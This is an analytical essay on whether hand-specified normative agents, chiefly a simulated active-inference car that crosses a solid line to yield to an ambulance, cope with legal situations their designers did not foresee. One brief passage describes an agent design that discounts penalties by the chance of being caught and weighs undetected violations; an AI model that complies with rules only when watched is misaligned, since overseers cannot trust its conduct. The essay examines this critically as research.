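# Do hand-specified normative agents generalise to legal situations their designers did not foresee?

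## Normative agents and the situations their designers leave out

A normative agent is a decision-making program that represents norms, which are rules that oblige, forbid or permit something, and takes them into account when it acts. Norms can be legal, social or ethical. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) gives traffic law, queuing and fairness in automated decisions as examples. Engineers mostly work with legal norms, which people have agreed on explicitly. *Engineering norm-aware BDI agents*, by Winikoff, Dignum and colleagues, describes such norms as "explicitly given and engineered into the system".

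A car does not have to be a normative agent to obey the rule that drivers must stop at a red light. If a programmer connects the camera to the brakes, the car stops on red although nothing in its software represents stopping as a duty. A normative agent stores the rule as data. Winikoff and colleagues write rules in a five-part format that Crawford and Ostrom introduced. In this format, the red-light rule applies to drivers, its force is "must", its aim is to stop behind the line, its condition is that the light shows red, and the consequence of a breach is a fine.

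A normative agent has to do more than hold a rule. Kampik, Mansour and colleagues (2022), in *Governance of Autonomous Agents on the Web*, expect a norm-aware agent to recognise norms, decide whether to follow them, and adapt its behaviour if it does. Yan, Nardin and colleagues (2024), in *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions*, ask for slightly more, including the ability to recognise new norms. That ability is demanding, and Winikoff and colleagues leave rules that change at run time to future work because the agent would have to acquire new plans while running.

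Many of these agents are hand-specified, meaning that a designer wrote down their possible situations, beliefs, preferences and rule priorities, and the agent learned none of them. Kampik and colleagues point out that people who draft norms in advance for an open environment will always miss some eventualities, and the same is true of people who design agents. The problem of generalisation is how an agent behaves in the situations its designer did not foresee.

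### Removing an action, or putting a price on it

One of the two older ways to build the red-light rule into a car is to remove the forbidden action. While the light is red, the program deletes "drive on" from the car's available actions, and the planner chooses from the rest. Researchers call this regimentation, and Yan and colleagues find it in most of the agent designs they review. The NoA design filters out every action that would violate a norm the agent has adopted, while Normative AgentSpeak(L) suppresses whole plans that contain a forbidden step.

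Regimentation guarantees compliance with the rules as the designer coded them, but it has two weaknesses. First, regimenting every action is often difficult or impossible, as *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* (2015) points out. Second, and more important for unforeseen cases, a deleted action is unavailable even when somebody needs it. *Governing Governance* (2017) gives the example of an emergency in which a driver has to exceed the speed limit. A designer can add an exception for emergencies, but only after thinking of it.

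The alternative is to leave the action on the list and attach a penalty, so that the agent may break the rule if the benefit outweighs the penalty. *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full Edition)* (Shams, De Vos and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a program that plans earthquake relief. Running a hospital has a value of 25, and the hospital needs water. A rule requires the program to stop water distribution for two time units once it detects poison, and breaking the rule carries a penalty of 10. The program adds up the value of the goals that each plan achieves, subtracts the penalties, and chooses the plan with the highest total. If stopping the water meant losing the hospital, a plan that broke the rule to keep the hospital running would score 15 (25 minus 10), and the program would choose it over a plan that achieved nothing.

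Few people would endorse that choice without asking how poisonous the water was, but the calculation doesn't include that information. The designer has reduced the reason for the rule to the number 10, which stays the same whatever the poison. Some designs also discount the penalty by the chance of getting caught. Yan and colleagues describe one, by Fagundes and colleagues, in which the agent compares the expected value of obeying with that of a violation that might go undetected. A car designed this way would treat a red light with a camera differently from one without.

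Sorting real designs into these two groups takes some judgement. Yan and colleagues place a design called NBDI among those that filter out violations, while Winikoff and colleagues say it can violate a norm. Under either method, somebody also has to decide what the absence of a rule means. Shams and colleagues assume that everything is permitted unless a rule explicitly prohibits it. This is reasonable for a small, closed problem, but for a car on a public road it means that any dangerous manoeuvre nobody thought to prohibit is allowed.

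### What the designer fixes

Much of this work builds on the belief-desire-intention (BDI) architecture. *BDI Agents* (Rao and Georgeff, 1995) explains it using an air-traffic management system that was then being tested at Sydney airport. Beliefs are the program's information about its surroundings, desires are its objectives and their priorities, and intentions are the course of action it has currently chosen. A belief may be just a variable or a database entry. Because the world changes while the program computes, reconsidering everything at every step may be too slow. The program therefore commits to intentions, but if it never reconsiders them, it may carry out a plan that no longer makes sense.

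According to Winikoff and colleagues, each plan in programming languages of this family names the goal it serves, a condition under which it applies, and the steps to take. A car with the goal of crossing a junction might have one plan to drive on if the light is green and another to stop and wait if it is red. The program checks the conditions against its beliefs, discards the plans that do not apply, and picks from the rest. A variant called BOID adds obligations to beliefs, desires and intentions, and settles clashes with a priority order the designer sets in advance. According to Yan and colleagues, an agent in this scheme counts as selfish if it ranks desires first and socially responsible if it ranks obligations first.

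"Fixed by the designer" therefore covers the list of situations the agent can tell apart, the beliefs that connect what it senses to those situations, its preferences among outcomes, and the priorities between its rules. Winikoff and colleagues built a commuter program to demonstrate their method. The agent can walk, share a ride, drive or take the train, and train passengers must hold a ticket or risk a fine. The developer writes the plans and their conditions, and marks the point in the journey at which the ticket rule takes effect. Marking that point requires local knowledge, since some stations sell tickets only before boarding. The developer also assigns scores of 3 for the cost of a shared ride, 2 for driving, 1 for a ticket and 1.5 for the fine the agent should anticipate, and writes the preferences that turn such scores into a choice.

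In *Normative active inference*, Constant, Albarracin and Friston (2025) made the same kinds of decision for a simulated car that is beside a solid line when it detects a siren. They acknowledge that their model is built for one task and does not learn from experience.

Designers build some assumptions into an agent without stating them in the code. Rao and Georgeff note in a footnote that such implicit assumptions, for instance about a sensor's accuracy, sometimes fail in practice. Exceptions are also a problem. Alcaraz observes that users of explicit-rule systems often have to write the norms by hand, and that finding the reasons that suspend a norm, or the further reasons that reinstate it, can be even harder.

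An agent could instead learn by trial and error, with penalties for prohibited acts. Alcaraz grants that this copes better with complicated environments, but it doesn't guarantee exactly what the agent has learned. Hybrid designs pair a learning agent with a separate module that reasons over explicit rules, but a person or another algorithm must still supply those rules.

### Three grades of novelty

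The word "unforeseen" is too vague to describe what can go wrong. For example, a car's model might contain three yes-or-no facts: whether the light is red, whether an emergency vehicle is approaching from behind, and whether a pedestrian is on the crossing. The car's rules require it to stop at red, let emergency vehicles pass, and give way to pedestrians. The designer has ranked the pedestrian rule above the other two but has not ranked those two against each other.

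Grade one, the mildest form of novelty, is a new combination or sequence of modelled contexts. For example, the light is green, an ambulance is coming up behind, and a pedestrian steps out. The designer never tried these together, but the model has a variable for every fact and a ranking that decides the case. Grade one is also the most common form, because the number of combinations grows quickly. Ten yes-or-no facts give 1,024 combinations, not counting the order in which they occur.

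Grade two is a conflict between modelled rules that has no set priority. For example, the car is waiting at a red light with an ambulance behind it, and the only way to make room is to roll over the stop line. A program will usually do something anyway. In the commuter program, two options can tie for best, and the programming platform's ordinary selection mechanism then picks one for reasons unrelated to law. The missing priority is harder to notice when rules carry penalties, because any two numbers can be compared. The program will follow the rule with the larger penalty, even if the designer set the penalties for running a red light and blocking an ambulance separately, without considering that the two rules might conflict.

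Grade three covers situations that involve a fact or rule absent from the model. For example, if a power cut puts the traffic lights out, a car whose variable for the light has only the values "red" and "not red" must classify the dead signal as one or the other. If a police officer in the junction waves traffic through on red, a car with no variable for police officers may well classify the officer as a pedestrian blocking the road, and wait.

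The term "unparameterised situation" covers grades two and three, but not grade one. In grade two the model lacks a setting (the missing priority), and in grade three it lacks a variable (the missing officer). The grade depends on the model as well as the event, so the same officer is a grade-three situation for one car but routine for another whose designer included her in the model.

### Lawful, aware, competent

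When an agent acts in a situation its designers did not foresee, we can ask whether the act was lawful, whether the agent noticed that the situation was outside its model, and whether a competent person would have done the same. People often treat these as one question. Demonstrations encourage this, because designers naturally pick cases in which the model includes everything relevant and the lawful course is also the sensible one.

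The dead traffic light shows the difference between obeying the law, recognising an unfamiliar situation and responding as a good driver would. A car that classifies the dead light as red will wait indefinitely for it to turn green. It may not be breaking any rule, but a learner driver would do better. Another car might detect that the signal matches nothing it knows and stop in its lane. Detecting the problem is useful, but stopping there may be illegal and is probably not what an experienced driver would do. Conversely, people may approve of a driver speeding in an emergency whether or not the law makes an exception for it.

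An agent notices a gap in its model, in the strict sense needed here, only if something in the program changes because no description in the model fits the situation. Uncertainty alone is not enough. A faint siren may leave the car unsure whether there is an emergency, but its model includes both "emergency" and "no emergency". A confidence score over the agent's own list of actions, such as the one Constant and colleagues compute, is not necessarily a signal that no description fits.

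Being able to break a rule "knowingly" is also not enough for an agent to handle situations its designers did not foresee. Winikoff and colleagues use the word for an agent that weighs a known fine against a known ticket price. Before they add the ticket rule to their program, the same agent rides the train without a ticket and does not represent this as wrong.

The three questions also need different tests. Testing competence means comparing the agent with people, who may disagree among themselves, while testing awareness means looking inside the program. Testing lawfulness means consulting the law, which may have no ready answer in unforeseen cases either. Legal terms have what philosophers of law call open texture, which means that their meaning does not settle every new case.

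### Where evidence could come from

The most direct evidence is the model itself. When designers publish their variables and numbers, anyone can check what the agent can represent and which variables are missing. Inspecting the model cannot show how often the situations it leaves out occur on real roads.

Simulations show how an agent behaves, but usually in scenarios that its designers wrote. *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road* (2022) describes a system by Bhuiyan that encoded the overtaking rules of Queensland, Australia. Bhuiyan simulated overtaking scenarios and had domain experts interpret them. Using outside experts keeps designers from judging their own work, but it does not add scenarios that nobody imagined. A sharper test of grade three would put a fact in the simulated world and deliberately leave it out of the agent's model.

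Experiments with people can examine two things that simulations take for granted. If several programmers encode the same statute, differences between their versions indicate whether gaps come from individual carelessness or from the task itself. Asking ordinary people when a driver may break a rule provides a standard of competence that does not come from the designer, although their answers may differ from what they would do at the wheel.

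Deployed systems are the only source of evidence whose cases arise in practice. Failures attract investigations and uneventful successes mostly do not, so the record is better evidence that a kind of failure happens than of how often it happens. Language models given their rules in ordinary language provide a different comparison, because nobody has to list in advance the situations they can describe. If such a model fails on the same unforeseen cases as a hand-specified agent, variables missing from the agent's specification cannot be the whole explanation.

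## A simulated car that must choose between a solid line and a siren

In November 2025, Constant and colleagues simulated a car in a simple driving scenario. The car starts in the left lane and may cross into the right lane only where the line between them is dashed. If it crosses a solid line, other drivers honk. When an emergency vehicle approaches, the car must yield by moving into the right lane, even across a solid line. The simulated car waits for a dashed line when no emergency vehicle is approaching, but when it hears a siren, it crosses the solid line despite the honking.

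### How a law changes a choice

Constant and colleagues base their account of law on economic legal analysis, which treats people as rational choosers who pursue the outcomes they rank highest, weighted by probability. A preference in this sense is a ranking of properties within some domain, as when a car buyer ranks air conditioning above paint colour. They consider three places where a legal rule could enter this account of choice.

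The rule might change the preference ranking itself. For example, a buyer who preferred blacked-out windows to air conditioning might rank air conditioning first after learning that such windows are illegal. Constant and colleagues accept that people's tastes can come to reflect the law as they grow up, but doubt that this happens in real time. If a new bill lowered the drinking age from 18 to 14, a teenager would not suddenly prefer alcohol to a chocolate bar.

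Alternatively, the rule might leave the ranking unchanged but alter the buyer's beliefs about what will happen. The buyer still likes blacked-out windows, but a new tariff makes it unlikely that a car with them will arrive on time, so the buyer settles for air conditioning. According to the paper, this view is too inflexible for coexisting, competing expectations. A buyer may prefer air conditioning unless the two countries reach a trade agreement, and also hold a different preference in case they do.

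The paper adopts the view that the law sets a context, and the context determines which of several preference rankings applies. For example, a firm with an emissions allowance can pursue profit freely until it reaches the threshold, after which it must take a penalty into account. Similarly, someone might prefer ice cream in summer and hot chocolate in winter.

Constant and colleagues like the context view because it lets several sets of preferences coexist and doesn't require an account of how law changes preferences or beliefs. The second reason is one of convenience, and the drawback is that somebody has to list the contexts in advance and write a ranking for each.

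### What the car can represent

The paper uses active inference, a modelling framework in which an agent infers the hidden state that probably caused its observations. The agent then picks the course of action with the lowest expected free energy, a score explained below. "Belief" and "preference" are technical terms here for numbers in tables.

The car's hidden state has three factors. Location has four values: the start, a decision point in the left lane (the paper's "dilemma zone"), the crossing, and the target position in the right lane. The line rule is either "stay" or "cross", and the situation is either "normal" or "emergency". This gives 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible states. A road can be in more than 16 states. Van Oostrum, Langer and Ay (2024) note in *A Concise Mathematical Description of Active Inference in Discrete Time* that an agent usually has far fewer internal states than its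 environment.

The model treats a legal rule as a hidden state because a driver cannot see a rule and has to infer what the traffic code requires from paint on the road. Constant and colleagues call such signs deontic cues, meaning cues to what one ought to do. The idea builds on *Regimes of Expectations* (Constant, Ramstead and colleagues, 2019), which introduced a quantity called "deontic value" to model social conformity. The car observes its own location, the line (solid or dashed), the siren (on or off) and honking (on or off).

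Four tables, labelled A to D, connect all this. Table A gives the probability of each observation in each state:

- The car always observes its own location correctly.
- At the decision point and the crossing, it always sees a solid line if the rule is "stay" and a dashed one if the rule is "cross". At the start and the target, the line observation carries no information.
- It hears a siren with probability 87.5% in an emergency and 12.5% otherwise.
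- It hears honking in only one case, which is when it is crossing while the rule is "stay".

Table B describes how states change. The car can either stay where it is or steer. Each time it steers, it moves one step, from the start to the decision point, then to the crossing, then to the target, and then back to the crossing. The car cannot influence the line rule or the emergency, but both can change on their own. Table D holds the initial beliefs. The car is certain that it is at the start, unsure which line rule applies, and gives an emergency a probability of 12.5%.

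Table C holds the agent's preferences. In an ordinary active inference model, it contains one set of scores for each kind of observation. Constant and colleagues make these preferences context-dependent by adding a dimension for the context, so the agent can prefer different outcomes in different legal situations. The car prefers the target location mildly in a normal situation and much more strongly in an emergency. It has the same marked preference for not being honked at in every context. All the other scores are zero.

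Because of those zeros, the car has no preference against crossing a solid line as such. It keeps its lane because it expects honking if it crosses, an expectation encoded in table A. The line rule therefore affects the car by changing what it expects to happen, which is the belief view that the paper set aside. Only the emergency switches its preferences. A human driver who respected solid lines just to avoid being honked at would misunderstand what the lines are for.

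### Scoring a course of action

The car compares possible courses of action, which active inference researchers call policies and write as π. Each policy gets a score called its expected free energy, G:

G(π) = KL( q(o | π) ‖ p(o | c) ) + Σ q(s | π) · H( p(o | s) )

The first term is risk. q(o | π) is the probability of each observation o if the car follows policy π, and p(o | c) is the probability that table C assigns to that observation in context c. Active inference expresses preferences as probabilities, so a strongly preferred observation has a high value in table C. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. A policy has low risk if it leads to the observations the agent prefers.

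The second term is ambiguity. H measures how unpredictable the observations would be in each hidden state s that the policy might lead to, and the sum weights H by the probability of each state. At the start, the line observation is as unpredictable as a coin toss, so H is about 0.69. At the decision point, the line observation is fully predictable once the rule is known, so H is zero.

Van Oostrum and colleagues show that the same score can also be written as the negative sum of two benefits. One is how much the agent expects to learn about the hidden state, and the other is how well the expected observations match its preferences. This form helps explain why the car leaves the start even when it is not going to cross, since moving up to the decision point reveals which line is there.

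The car then turns the scores into probabilities with a function called softmax, which favours policies with a low G. *Realising Active Inference in Variational Message Passing* (2021) writes this step as

P(π) = σ(−γ G(π))

where σ is the softmax function and γ (gamma) is the policy precision, the agent's confidence in its choice between courses of action. Suppose there are two policies and one scores 2 points better than the other. With a gamma of 1, the agent gives the better policy a probability of 88%. With a gamma of 2 the figure rises to 98%, and with a gamma of 0.5 it falls to 73%. As *Dopamine, reward learning, and active inference* explains, the agent does not keep gamma fixed but updates it from moment to moment.

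Constant and colleagues describe gamma differently, as the negative average of the expected free energy, with a maximum of 0 when the agent is certain what to do. That maximum fits this definition, because neither risk nor ambiguity can be negative. But gamma can then be low when every available policy leads to an unwelcome outcome, even if one policy is plainly the best. The paper's plots are therefore a safer guide to rises and falls in gamma than to exact levels of confidence.

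### How many sirens it takes

The car updates its belief about the emergency with Bayes' rule, which multiplies the prior probability of each possibility by the probability of the observation under that possibility, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Before hearing anything, the car gives an emergency a probability of 12.5%. If it then hears a siren, the product is 0.125 × 0.875, or about 0.109, for "emergency" and 0.875 × 0.125 for "normal". The two products are equal, so the car now gives an emergency a probability of exactly 50%.

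The car starts with odds of 1 to 7 that there is an emergency. A siren is seven times as likely in an emergency as in a normal situation, so each siren observation multiplies the odds by seven. If the situation stays constant, the odds are 1 to 1 after one siren observation (a 50% belief in an emergency), 7 to 1 after two (87.5%) and 49 to 1 after three (98%).

Each silent step divides the odds that something is wrong by seven. The car's belief falls from 12.5% to 2% after one such step and to about 0.3% after two, so it would soon be almost certain that nothing was wrong. Yet Constant and colleagues report that it remains uncertain throughout the quiet runs.

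The likely reason is that table B allows the situation to switch. Suppose, for illustration, that it has a 10% chance of switching at each step. After one silent step, the car's belief that there is an emergency is 2%, but it rises to about 12% before the next observation because an emergency may have begun. The same assumption hardly affects the response to a run of sirens, with the third siren raising the belief to about 97% instead of 98%.

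### Why the car accepts the honking

At the decision point beside a solid line, the car can stay where it is, or steer twice and reach the target. The scores here are illustrative, not the paper's own. Being honked at scores −3 in every context, while reaching the target scores 1 in a normal situation and 5 in an emergency. The siren is equally audible in both lanes and the car has already seen the line, so it would learn no more from one policy than from the other, and only the preference scores decide between them. For simplicity, each outcome counts once and gamma is 1.

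In a normal situation, crossing scores −3 for the honking and +1 for the target lane, a total of −2, while staying scores 0. The car gives crossing a probability of 12%. In an emergency, the honking still scores −3 but the target lane scores +5, so the total rises to 2 and the probability of crossing to 88%.

If the car is unsure whether there is an emergency, it can average the two target scores, weighted by its belief. After one siren, it puts the chance of an emergency at 50%, so the target is worth 3, which exactly cancels the honking and makes the car equally likely to cross or not. After two sirens, the target is worth 4.5 and the probability of crossing is 82%. The car listens for a siren at the start and again at the decision point, so in an emergency it will typically have heard two before it chooses.

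This still assigns a penalty to a violation, as older designs did, but the benefit weighed against that penalty now depends on the legal situation. The designer still has to set the values correctly. If the target were worth only 2 in an emergency, the car would stay in front of the ambulance.

How far ahead the car plans also matters, because expected free energy adds up over the steps of a policy. With the same illustrative scores, a car that planned far enough ahead to count four steps in the target lane would get 4 − 3 = 1 for crossing a solid line on an empty, silent road. According to the paper, its authors chose their values to illustrate what the approach can do.

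### The seven conditions

Constant and colleagues ran the car under seven conditions. In each, the car makes ten decisions in sequence and can plan four steps ahead. The experimenters set the line rule and the situation at every step, and the car has to infer both from what it observes.

| Condition | Line | Emergency | Behaviour | Policy precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Solid | None | Moves to the decision point and stays there | Low |
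| 2 | Solid | Throughout | Crosses to the target lane and gets honked at | Spikes at the crossing |
| 3 | Dashed | None | Crosses to the target lane | Low |
| 4 | Dashed | Throughout | Crosses to the target lane | Rises progressively |
| 5 | Solid, later dashed | None | Waits at the decision point, then crosses when the line becomes dashed | Low throughout |
| 6 | Solid, later dashed | Throughout | Crosses soon after hearing the siren, while the line is still solid, and gets honked at | Rises with the siren |
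| 7 | Solid, later dashed | Begins at the fourth step | Much as in condition 6, but hesitates slightly longer | Rises once the siren settles the situation |

The argument depends mostly on the comparison between conditions 1 and 2. The line is the same in both, but the car behaves differently because the siren changes which preferences apply.

Constant and colleagues see the low precision in condition 1 as a virtue and call it vigilance. They argue that a car that was certain of its context would be useless, because it would either treat every situation as an emergency and constantly break basic rules, or be too rigid to react when a siren sounded.

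Condition 3 fits that reading less well. The car is crossing a dashed line on a quiet road, which is legal and ordinary, yet its precision is still low. Across the seven conditions, precision rises when there is an emergency and stays low when there isn't, regardless of the line. It seems to track whether the siren has made the situation clear more than whether the car faces a hard choice.

This affects the paper's suggestion to show the car's precision as a coloured light on its roof. Drivers who reach a junction at the same moment could see how confident the car is and decide who should go first. Judging by conditions 1, 3 and 5, the light would signal low confidence during most ordinary driving, and other drivers would probably learn to ignore it.

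A much simpler program that crosses if the line is dashed or the siren is on, and otherwise waits, would also reproduce the car's choices about crossing in all seven conditions. Active inference could add better judgement when the siren is unreliable. The simple program would swerve across a solid line at the first false alarm, whereas a car that weighs evidence might wait for a second siren.

The paper doesn't test this advantage. It reports that no siren sounds in condition 1, but according to table A the car should hear one 12.5% of the time even when there is no emergency. If the simulated world produces sounds at that rate, only about 26% of ten-step runs would have no false alarm. The paper gives no error rates over repeated runs, so we can't tell how often a false alarm would make the car cross a solid line.

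### Face validity and a module for one task

Constant and colleagues' main claim for the simulation is the modest one that it supports the "face validity" of context-dependent preferences, meaning that the behaviour looks, on inspection, like what the idea is supposed to capture. The behaviour does look that way, but the car did not have to discover the exception to the rule, because the designers wrote in a strong preference for the target lane during emergencies. The result therefore shows that the framework can express such an exception.

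They describe the model as a bespoke "normative module" that a larger agent could use in particular situations, such as yielding to an ambulance.

They concede that this one-task model does not learn from experience, but add that an agent could learn the numbers in the tables. A simulated pedestrian, for example, could pick up local habits about crossing on red, which they say are relaxed in France and strict in Germany. Under the standard learning rule that van Oostrum and colleagues set out, the agent keeps counts for the entries in tables A, B and D, and after each run it increases the counts for the states it believes it was in. This changes the numbers in the tables but adds no rows.

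Constant and colleagues claim more broadly that context-dependent preferences can accommodate any conflict of norms in which the context determines whether a behaviour is permitted, provided that the agent receives an observation indicating the context. That is plausible as a claim about what designers could build, but the condition is demanding because the designer must already have included both the context and an observation indicating it in the model.

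The paper's conclusion goes further and presents such modules as a "safety valve" for autonomous systems. It argues that if a car yielded to an ambulance and caused a crash, the crash would be explainable in light of what a legally rational human would have done. This claim needs evidence about what people do in that position, which the paper does not provide. It does not compare the car's choices with those of drivers or report anyone's judgement of them.

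Computational phenotyping, which Constant and colleagues mention, could provide such evidence. In this established psychiatric procedure, researchers search for the preference settings that best explain a person's choices. Applying it to drivers who hear a siren beside a solid line would show whether any setting of this model matches what they do.

All seven conditions are grade-one tests, because they involve only combinations and sequences of contexts already in the model. Conditions 1 to 4 cover the four ways of pairing a line with a situation, and conditions 5 to 7 change the line, the situation or both partway through. The designers set the priority between the solid line and the siren before the first run by making the target lane worth more in an emergency.

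## What the simulated car would do outside its model

Constant and colleagues describe their model in enough detail to work out what the car would do in situations they did not simulate. The four cases below are derived from the published model, and nobody has reported running them as experiments.

In each case, the car receives four observations at every step: its location, the line, the siren and any honking. A new fact that changes none of these has no effect on what the car does, and if one of them does change, the car attributes the change to a cause already in its tables.

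| Case | What the model lacks | Modelled situation the case collapses into | What the car does |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pedestrian is in the right lane | Anything about who or what is in the lane | Whichever one the line and siren indicate | Crosses if the line is dashed or a siren is sounding |
| A siren sounds on another road | The emergency vehicle's position and route | Emergency | Crosses, even over a solid line |
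| A police officer signals the car to stop | The signal, the duty to obey it, and the car's speed | Whichever one the line and siren indicate | Carries on as if the officer were absent |
| The law does not excuse crossing a solid line for an ambulance | The jurisdiction | Solid line with an emergency (condition 2) | Crosses unlawfully |

All four are grade-three cases, because each involves a fact or a rule that the model leaves out.

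### A pedestrian, a distant siren, an officer and a border

A pedestrian standing in the right lane has no effect on what the car does. If the line is dashed, the car's model classifies the situation as condition 3, and the car steers into the pedestrian's lane. It does the same if the line is solid and a siren is sounding. If the line is solid and there is no siren, the car stays in its lane, and the pedestrian is safe only because the line is solid.

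A real car would have a separate system that brakes for people, and it would probably prevent the collision. It is fair to count on that system, because Constant and colleagues intend their model as a module within a larger agent. But the module would still select the crossing for as long as the siren sounded. The engineer who let the brakes override the module would have decided that a pedestrian matters more than an ambulance's progress.

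The car detects a siren on a parallel street. Its model has no variable for where the emergency vehicle is, so the only alternative to an emergency is a false alarm. In Table A, false alarms are independent and each has a probability of 12.5%, so the probability of three in a row is about 0.2%. But a real siren two streets away keeps sounding. After three observations, the car's estimated probability of an emergency is 98%, and it crosses a solid line to make way for a vehicle that is on another street.

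Making the siren less informative would instead cause the car to hold up real ambulances. If the car expected a siren with probability 60% in an emergency and 40% otherwise, and the situation stayed constant, it would need ten siren observations to become as sure of an emergency as two make it now. Human drivers use other information. Under rule 219 in *Road users requiring extra care (204 to 225)*, a chapter of the UK Highway Code, they should consider the route of the emergency vehicle before acting.

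A police officer who stands at the roadside and signals the car to stop has no more effect on it than the pedestrian does. If the officer is following in a patrol car with the siren on, the simulated car infers an emergency and moves over to let the officer past, which could be mistaken for obeying an order to stop.

The model also has no action for stopping, which is what the officer wants the car to do. The car can stay at its current location or steer to the next one, and the model does not record its speed. To include the officer, a designer would have to add an observation for the signal, a state for the duty to stop, an action for stopping, a way to tell a stationary car from a moving one, and matching preferences. The model would need similar additions for other people with authority over traffic, such as school crossing patrols. Under rule 210, British drivers must stop when a patrol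 shows a "Stop for children" sign.

The last case is a change of country. Constant and colleagues assume that an emergency entitles a driver to cross a solid line, but British guidance does not support this. Rule 219 of the Highway Code advises drivers to let an emergency vehicle pass "while complying with all traffic signs", and *Updates*, the government's list of amendments to the Code, shows no change to that rule between August 2019 and October 2025. *Be Blue Light Aware*, an advice page from SECAmb, an ambulance service in south-east England, says drivers should not make way if they would have to break the law to do so.

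The closest British equivalent to the car's solid line is a pair of white lines with the nearer one solid. According to *Lines and lane markings on the road*, drivers must not cross it except to enter premises or a side road, pass a stationary vehicle, or overtake a bicycle, horse or road maintenance vehicle moving at 10 mph or less. These exceptions do not include making way for an ambulance.

A mirror-image version of the car, for traffic that keeps left, would still treat this road as condition 2 and cross. If the car never left Britain, its designer could correct this by changing one number. With the illustrative scores used earlier, lowering the target lane's value in an emergency from 5 to 1 would make crossing a solid line always score −2, so the car would wait. A car that travelled between countries would need a new variable.

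That variable would still miss part of the British position. *A Legal Logic Programming Framework for Autonomous Vehicles* (Sartor and Wyner, 2025) encodes parts of the Highway Code as logic rules and includes the need to let an emergency vehicle pass among the circumstances that may mitigate a violation. In its design, a camera can detect that a car has broken a rule, and a separate program called the validator then determines whether the car deserves a penalty. An act can therefore be a violation and still go unpunished. The simulated car has no category for unpunished violations, because an emergency only makes the target lane more valuable.

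### What the solid line is for

The car's model penalises honking but not collisions. The penalty for crossing a solid line is the same whether the right lane is empty or contains a lorry. Road authorities use solid lines largely because crossing is dangerous in some places, such as where a bend hides oncoming traffic. The model omits that purpose, so the car cannot distinguish a crossing that endangers someone from one that only annoys other drivers.

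According to the Highway Code's *General rules, techniques and advice for all drivers and riders*, the Code's rules never give anyone the right of way, and drivers should always give way if this can help to avoid an incident. A car cannot follow that advice if it cannot predict incidents.

A designer could add collisions as an outcome, with a strong preference against them, and a variable for whether the lane is occupied. This would deal with the pedestrian in plain view but not with the bend, where the danger is that nobody can see whether the lane is occupied, so the car would also need a variable for visibility. The designer would have to work through the reasons for the line in this way and rely on having thought of them all.

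### Savage's small worlds

The statistician Leonard Savage used two proverbs to discuss the general problem in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). Taken literally, "look before you leap" would require a person to list every possible state of the world, and every consequence of every act, before choosing anything. Savage thought nobody could plan even a picnic this way. What people do is closer to "cross that bridge when you come to it". They analyse a "small world", a simplified description with few enough states to list, and leave everything else until it comes up. Later writers call situations whose possible states nobody can list in advance "large worlds".

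Savage's theory covers how to choose within a small world. He had no precise rule for deciding whether a particular small world suits the problem, and regarded this as a matter of judgement and experience.

The simulated car's model has 16 states, and the car reasons sensibly within it. Bayes' rule divides all of the car's belief among those states, leaving none for the possibility that something else is happening. Before the car set off, Constant and colleagues judged that these states were adequate for the road. A human driver makes that judgement while driving, and can revise it when a police officer steps into the road.

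### Accommodating any conflict

Constant and colleagues claim that their construct can accommodate any normative conflict. This could mean that a designer could write a table for each conflict, or that a single table could handle every conflict, including those nobody has thought of.

The weaker claim holds for the four cases, since a designer could add each one to the model, given suitable sensors and actions. But the claim is only about what the format can represent, and the existing model does not include these cases.

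The paper's wording fits the weaker claim, since it attributes this generality to the construct and not to the simulated car. But its conclusion needs the stronger claim. Constant and colleagues suggest that a normative module could help mitigate the risks of autonomous systems, and they include "unidentified" risks, which stem from unpredictable harm. A preference table is unlikely to have a column for harm that nobody predicted.

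### The number of columns

Even for conflicts that a designer does foresee, the preference table quickly becomes large. A model with k contexts, each with two values, needs 2^k columns, one for each combination. The published car has two contexts, the line rule and the emergency, so it has four combinations.

The four cases would add at least four more contexts: whether someone is in the lane, whether the emergency vehicle is coming this way, whether an officer is signalling, and whether local law excuses crossing the line. Six contexts would require 64 columns and raise the number of hidden states from 16 to 256. Twenty contexts would require 1,048,576 columns.

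No designer would fill in a million columns by hand. Scoring each context separately and adding the scores would take only two columns per context, or 40 for 20 contexts. But this assumes that each context has the same effect whatever the others are, and legal exceptions usually violate that assumption.

Suppose the target lane should be worth 1 without a siren and 5 with one where the law excuses crossing, but 1 in both situations on the British road. The siren would then have to add 4 in the first country and nothing in Britain. If the scores are simply added, the siren must add the same amount everywhere, so no choice of numbers gives the right result in both places.

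The designer can restore the missing combination by writing a special entry for "siren in Britain". This is a sensible compromise, since most contexts probably do not interact, but someone has to know which ones do. If the designer overlooks an interaction, the table still produces a score, with no indication that it is a guess.

Sartor and Wyner instead accept that nobody can list every abnormal situation. Their version of the stop-sign rule applies unless "there is an exception for the vehicle", so it stays short however many exceptions arise. One exception covers emergency vehicles. Another covers any vehicle that supplies its own justification while it is running, such as taking a patient to hospital.

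As written, Sartor and Wyner's example accepts any justification. The car also uses a crude safety test. If it can see another road user it might hit, it follows the rules that would prevent a collision. Sartor and Wyner call this a proof of concept and have not yet formally defined how a justification bears on an action. Their open exception allows for unforeseen cases but gives the car no way to judge whether an exception is a good one. Lawyers have methods for deciding which rule prevails, including general priority rules.

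### Whether the car would notice

A car that could not handle a new situation might still recognise that something was wrong and slow down or ask for help. Constant and colleagues suggest that policy precision could support "principled caution in ambiguous contexts". In their simulation, however, the ambiguity is always between contexts already in the model.

The car calculates its precision from its beliefs and preferences, which depend only on its tables and the four observations. A pedestrian in the lane changes none of these, so precision stays the same. When the siren comes from another street, precision rises as the car becomes surer of an emergency. On the British road, precision should spike at the crossing, as it does in condition 2. An alarm set for low precision would therefore sound during most ordinary driving, but not when the car wrongly crossed a solid line because of a siren.

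A better candidate is the improbability of what the car observes. Statisticians call this surprise and define it as −ln p(o), where p(o) is the probability the model gave to an observation before it arrived. At the start, the car gives a 22% probability to hearing a siren, so a siren has a surprise of about 1.5 and silence about 0.25. Active inference programs already compute an upper bound on surprise, called variational free energy, when they infer hidden states.

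Unlike precision, which depends on how the car's own options score, surprise depends on how well the model predicted what happened. Suppose another driver honks as a warning while the car is crossing a dashed line towards the pedestrian. According to table A, a dashed line is impossible if the rule is "stay", and honking is impossible if the rule is "cross". No state in the model fits both observations, so the surprise is infinite, or very large in a program that replaces zeros with tiny numbers. Surprise provides a signal that precision does not, but the published design includes no response to it.

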